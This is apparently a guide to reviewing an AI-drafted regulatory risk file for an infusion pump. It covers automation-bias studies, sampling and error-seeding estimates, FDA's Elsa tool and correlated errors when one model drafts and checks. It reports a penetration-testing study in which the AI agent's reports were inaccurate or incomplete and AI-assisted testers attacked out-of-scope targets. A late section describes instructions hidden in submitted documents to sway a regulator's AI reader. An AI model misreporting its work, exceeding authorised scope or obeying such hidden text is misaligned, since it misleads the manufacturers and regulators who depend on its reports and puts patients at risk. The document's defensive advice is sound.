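*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a summer 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

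Neither training nor the freedom to ignore the AI and use ordinary references fully protected the doctors. But every doctor in the trial had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show whether they would have done better without it.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied a tool that cites its sources, as a model drafting the pump's file should. They had 46 physicians answer questions about skin conditions, first alone and then after seeing the tool's answer and citations. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

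The citations helped when the tool was right and hurt when it was wrong. In 48 cases, a physician had the right answer and the tool had the wrong one. Physicians who thought none of the citations supported the tool's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases (92%). Those who thought at least one citation supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23 (35%). The numbers are small, and some wrong answers may simply have been more convincing than others. Even so, a reviewer of the pump's file shouldn't stop checking once a citation looks relevant.

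Experienced reviewers are better at resisting wrong AI suggestions, but not good enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A good model would probably make fewer errors, but a long run of correct rows in the risk file could build trust in the same way.

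In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), specialists judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, which resembles judging whether a finding is above or below 7.0. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they replaced their own correct answer with a wrong one from the AI. The AI led them to correct their own mistakes in only 29. Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, which is a reason not to schedule the pump's review for the day before submission.

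### When assistance helps

The most relevant evidence for a security file is a study of penetration testing. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 participants by experience and gave one member of each pair an AI coding agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same network. The participants with AI made more valid findings and reached more machines, although the highest-scoring participant worked without it. The same AI working alone never gained a foothold on any internal machine, so the people contributed something important.

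Participants who used the AI attacked many more targets outside the authorised scope, and the AI's reports could be inaccurate or incomplete. Yu and colleagues checked every reported finding against records of what happened during the test. The pump's manufacturer should do the same, and should also compare the list of machines attacked with the scope it authorised.

Clinical results are mixed but improving. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, and another in which doctors with access to it made better decisions about patient care but took longer. Reviews from 2026 found that doctors with an LLM did better on average than doctors alone on several measures of diagnosis, but the effects varied widely and many of the studies reviewed had a substantial risk of bias.

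Doctors also catch many errors when they edit AI drafts. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 drafts, in which six had omissions and one described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who edited that draft removed the invented passage, but the least experienced left it in. When the physicians wrote notes without AI, they left out the same details as the model in 21 of 36 notes, so those details may not have been very important.

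*For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be particularly hard to catch because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. Doctors don't always adopt what a model writes. In the trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, software could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's assessments from those of doctors who hadn't. These doctors examined their own patients, so they had evidence that didn't come from the chatbot. A reviewer of the pump's file also needs independent evidence, which means checking the file against the test reports and sometimes the pump itself.

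### A review in six steps

The manufacturer can have the reviewer form a view of the most dangerous functions before reading what the model wrote about them.

| Step | What happens for the pump | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Independent look | The reviewer lists ways that a dose, an alarm or many pumps at once could go wrong, before opening the draft | Hazards the reviewer also overlooks |
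| 2. Source check | The reviewer opens the source of every claim about findings 1 to 7 and finding 10 | Errors in the source itself |
| 3. Sample | The reviewer checks randomly chosen claims from the rest of the file | Rare errors and missing material |
| 4. Search for omissions | The reviewer starts from the sources and looks for their important facts in the file | Facts that no source records |
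| 5. Recorded decisions | The reviewer accepts, edits or rejects each item and gives a reason | Careless decisions with plausible reasons |
| 6. Signature | The signer reads the results of the review and the list of open problems | Anything the reviewers missed |

The reviewer who takes the independent look should not have seen the draft or the engineers' earlier lists. Liu and Gao cite research showing that people rely less on an AI's advice if they have to decide before seeing it. But the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues also answered first, and they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the tool was wrong. So if the pump's reviewer lists a hazard and then drops it after reading the draft, the record should include the evidence that changed the reviewer's mind.

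The source check covers findings 1 to 7 because they score 7.0 or more, and finding 10 because its CVSS score is only a placeholder. The reviewer should read the source passage first, note what it establishes, and only then read the model's claim. This order makes it hard to mistake "we did not test libraries loaded by cable" for a successful test. No study has tested this order on safety documents, but it applies the same principle as the independent look.

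The layout of the file affects how well this works. Liu and Gao report that explanations can increase people's reliance on AI, but reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A reviewer who sees the claim and the source passage side by side can check the claim in a minute. A reviewer who has to search a 90-page report for the passage will be tempted to rely on the model's confident explanation instead.

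To find omissions, the reviewer works in the opposite direction, from the sources to the file. They might check the risk file for every limitation in the penetration test report, every open entry in the defect list and every complaint about the alarm. They should also compare the file with their own list from the first step. This would expose the missing alarm in the merged entry on network outages.

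Gangopadhyay and colleagues recommend recording reasons, especially for rejected hazards, accepted controls, decisions about residual risk and changes to risk scores. It also helps to record how long the review took. Someone who approved 300 items in 20 minutes spent an average of four seconds on each, which is too little time to open a test report.

The person who signs for the company vouches for the whole file but can't repeat every check. The reviewers should give that person a short account of which claims they checked, how they chose them, what errors they found and what remains unresolved. The company should then calculate a hash of the final file, so it can detect any later edit and send the edited part back to a reviewer before submission.

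### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the lower-harm parts of the file contain 1,000 claims. The reviewer picks 149 at random, checks each against its source and finds no errors. If 2% of the claims were wrong, the chance of picking 149 correct ones in a row would be:

0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.049, or just under 5%

The manufacturer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%. Nearly 20 wrong claims could remain, which may be tolerable for the description of the battery display but not for the alarm. This is why the high-severity findings get a full check instead of a sample.

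The calculation applies only if the reviewer picks the claims at random, rather than taking the first 149 or the ones that look easiest to check. For a file with only 200 claims, a sample of 149 would save little work, so the reviewer might as well read them all.

If the sample contains one error, the upper limit rises to about 3.1%. A plan that allowed for one error and still aimed for a 2% limit would have needed 236 claims from the start. The cause of the error may matter more than the percentage. If the model confused software versions 4.1 and 4.2 once, the reviewer should search for every other claim that mentions either version.

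The reviewer cannot find omissions by sampling claims from the file, however large the sample is, because it cannot include claims that the model left out.

### Estimating how many errors remain

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error they read. The manufacturer can test this by planting errors. Someone who isn't reviewing the file copies it, makes realistic changes to 20 claims in the copy and keeps a private list of the changes. One change might raise the number of pumps in the flood test from 1 to 20. Another might replace "pump rejected 11 of 12 altered libraries" with "pump rejected all 12".

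Suppose the reviewers find 14 of the 20 planted errors and also find 21 real ones. They have caught 70% of the planted errors. If they caught the same share of the real ones, then:

Real errors in the file = 21 / 0.70 = 30

Real errors still to find = 30 − 21 = 9

Nine remaining errors would justify another round of review, preferably by different people. The estimate is rough because 20 planted errors are too few to measure the reviewers' catch rate precisely. Finding 14 of 20 is consistent with a true rate of about 46% to 88%, so about 3 to 25 real errors could remain.

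The assumption that both kinds of error are equally easy to find is a larger problem. People tend to plant errors they can imagine, such as a wrong number, whereas a model's error may be a missing condition in an otherwise correct sentence. If reviewers were only half as likely to catch a real error as a planted one, they would have caught 35% of the real errors. The file would then have contained 60 real errors, and 39 would remain.

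The manufacturer should test separately whether reviewers notice omissions, by deleting entries from the test copy. Reviewers who catch 14 of 20 altered claims might notice only 3 of 10 deletions. The manufacturer must also make sure that no planted error reaches the regulator. The safest way is to keep the clean file under separate control, transfer to it only the corrections for real errors, and destroy the test copy or clearly mark it as a test copy.

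The catch rate also affects the sampling result. If reviewers recognise only 70% of errors, a clean sample of 149 claims supports an upper limit on the error rate of about 2.8% instead of 2%.

### FDA's AI tools for its reviewers

The people who receive the pump's file may also use a language model. In June 2025, FDA launched Elsa, an AI tool for its staff. Athni (2026) reports in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* that FDA intended the first version to help with tasks such as summarising reports of harm, comparing product labels and reviewing plans for clinical trials.

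According to RAPS, FDA officials told a conference that month that the agency had taken critical steps to ensure Elsa didn't hallucinate. In July, staff told CNN that it did hallucinate. The Decoder quotes one of them as saying that "anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable". Several said that Elsa invented studies or misrepresented research. Futurism quotes another employee, who complained that the extra vigilance it required wasted time.

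FDA's replies were not entirely consistent. Jeremy Walsh, then its chief AI officer, acknowledged that Elsa could hallucinate like other language models. According to Gizmodo, a spokesman said CNN had mischaracterised the information FDA gave it. The complaints came from a few employees and mainly concerned drug research, so we can't tell from them how often Elsa was wrong or how well the current version would handle a device file.

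The tools have since become more capable and more central to the agency's work. In December 2025, FDA gave all its employees access to AI agents, which they can choose to use for multi-step tasks, including premarket reviews and checks on those reviews. In May 2026, FDA released Elsa 4.0 and announced HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 sources of applications and other data from all its centres. The agency has begun connecting the two so that reviewers can query the data directly instead of uploading documents to each chat.

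Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* reports that the US health secretary told Congress that more than 90% of FDA reviewers use AI to speed up drug approvals. FDA officials also said that AI makes no regulatory decisions today, though they didn't rule it out for the future.

In its May announcement, FDA said that human experts verify all of Elsa's inputs, its analytic processes and how staff use its output. FDA doesn't appear to have published how its staff do these checks or how many errors they find. BioSpace's *FDA’s AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality* had already noted that it was unclear whether the agency had an effective way to evaluate Elsa's accuracy.

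Athni warns that an error in a connected system could spread through a review, and that reviewers who rely on AI summaries may lose the skill to criticise primary evidence. FDA dismissed about 3,500 employees in April 2025 before rehiring some of them, and fewer staff means less time to verify AI output. In July 2026, Bilodeau quoted an expert who said it was unclear who was in charge of AI across the agency. According to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*, FDA has since named a deputy commissioner for technology and AI, which may settle the question.

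Less is public about Europe, where notified bodies have published little about which models they use or how accurate those models are. Completeness checks like those at TÜV SÜD are safer than asking a model whether the evidence is convincing. But an assessor could still trust a result of "complete" too much, because a file can have text under every heading and still omit a hazard.

### The same model on both sides

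A second check works best when the two checkers make different mistakes. Suppose one model drafts the pump's file and another helps a regulator assess it, and each misses a certain kind of problem 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, both will miss the problem 1% of the time. But if they are copies of the same model reading the same documents, both could miss it almost 10% of the time.

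For example, the drafting model might generalize the result of the Wi-Fi test to "the pump rejects altered drug libraries". Another copy of the model may accept the broader sentence as an adequate summary for the same reason the first copy wrote it. The assessor then sees that the file and the AI check agree, but this agreement adds almost no evidence.

This could easily happen. Athni reports that FDA switched Elsa from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini, and many manufacturers use one or the other. A manufacturer can't reliably avoid the overlap by choosing a different developer, because FDA could switch again and its agents may use several models. Different models also make some of the same mistakes, as the tests of CVSS scoring showed.

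No published study appears to have measured the size of this effect on a regulatory file. The manufacturer can still reduce it by having a person check high-severity findings and by using ordinary software for checks with a definite answer, such as matching version numbers. The regulator can help by having its reviewers open some original test reports before they read any AI summary.

### Text that could influence an AI reader

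Planted instructions and false reassurances can sway a regulator's model as well as a manufacturer's. The pump's manufacturer might unknowingly pass on such text in, say, an outside company's penetration test report. The text might also be hidden in a supplier's document, in white on a white background or in a comment that nobody has opened.

Before submission, the manufacturer should extract all the text from each document with ordinary software and compare it with what a person sees on the page. If it finds hidden text in an outside report, it shouldn't quietly edit the report, because the regulator expects the original. It should ask the laboratory for an explanation and a clean copy, and keep both versions.

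Visible text can cause problems too. Hogan Lovells advises companies to make their submissions "AI-ready" by using consistent terms, tightening cross-references and linking conclusions to the underlying data. These changes help human readers just as much. But if a manufacturer repeats "this risk is fully controlled" in every chapter so that a model will include it in its summary, the manufacturer is trying to mislead the regulator, even though the words are visible.

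FDA doesn't appear to have explained publicly how Elsa handles instructions hidden in a submission, so manufacturers can't assume that the tool will ignore them.

### Whether to tell the regulator

Disclosure is voluntary for now, but the rules may become clearer. Eglovitch (2025) reports in *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity* that speakers at a legal conference asked FDA to explain how it intends to regulate AI that companies use to develop or make products but don't include in them.

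The best argument for disclosure is that it helps reviewers decide where to look. A reviewer who knows that a model summarised the penetration test can compare the summary with the original and check for missing conditions. If the manufacturer names the model, the reviewer can also avoid using a copy of it to assess the file. Disclosure also gives the manufacturer some protection, because an AI error discovered later will look worse if the company seems to have hidden how it happened.

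If a model proposed the grades or searched for threats, the explanation of methods that FDA asks for is incomplete if it omits the model's role.

There are also good reasons to hesitate about disclosing AI use. A reviewer may distrust sound work because a model drafted it, and ask questions that delay the pump without making it safer. The threshold for disclosure is also unclear. If using AI to correct a comma counts, nearly every file will carry the same notice and reviewers will ignore it. A detailed disclosure can also be wrong, for example if the engineers changed models halfway through and nobody updated the description.

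Disclosure doesn't shift any responsibility to the AI or its supplier.

The pump's manufacturer should disclose the model's role wherever its output affected the analysis, including the list of threats, the scores and the summaries of tests. Each method's description needs only one paragraph about the model and the human review. The manufacturer need not mention using the model to correct grammar. Disclosure takes little effort if the review was thorough. If the company would be embarrassed to describe its review, it should improve the review before deciding what to disclose.

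A company that does not disclose its use of AI should still keep records of it. Hogan Lovells advises companies that use AI for FDA documents to record human review, source checks and versions, so that they can explain the work if FDA asks.

### Correcting an error after submission

Suppose an engineer discovers, two weeks after submission, that the file claims protection against altered libraries loaded by cable, although nobody has tested that protection. The manufacturer should keep an unaltered copy of what it submitted and run the missing test to find out whether the claim is true. Correcting the sentence in the next version is not enough, because the reviewer may already be relying on the old one.

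The error is material, since it could change the decision on finding 6. The manufacturer should tell FDA promptly and not wait to see whether the reviewer notices. Once people at the company know a material statement is false, they can no longer claim to have left it in the file in good faith. The correction should identify the wrong statement, give the right one, and explain how it affects the risk assessment and the safety case. If the test will take a month, the company should report now that the evidence is missing and send the result later. In Europe, the company should tell the notified body and update the technical documentation.

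The engineers should also look for other errors with the same cause. If a model caused the error, a person should check the other summaries that version wrote against the original reports, because the model could easily have repeated the mistake. If they find more errors, the company can report them together, but it shouldn't delay reporting a serious one while it searches for the rest.

If the pump is already on sale, protecting patients comes before correcting the file. If the pump failed the cable test, someone could alter the dosing limits on pumps in use, so the manufacturer would have to warn hospitals, perhaps tell them to block the port, and prepare a software update. It would also have to follow the separate rules on reporting safety corrections. If the pump passed, it may need no change, but the manufacturer would still have to correct the file. A harmless mistake, such as a misspelt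 name, can wait for the file's next routine update.
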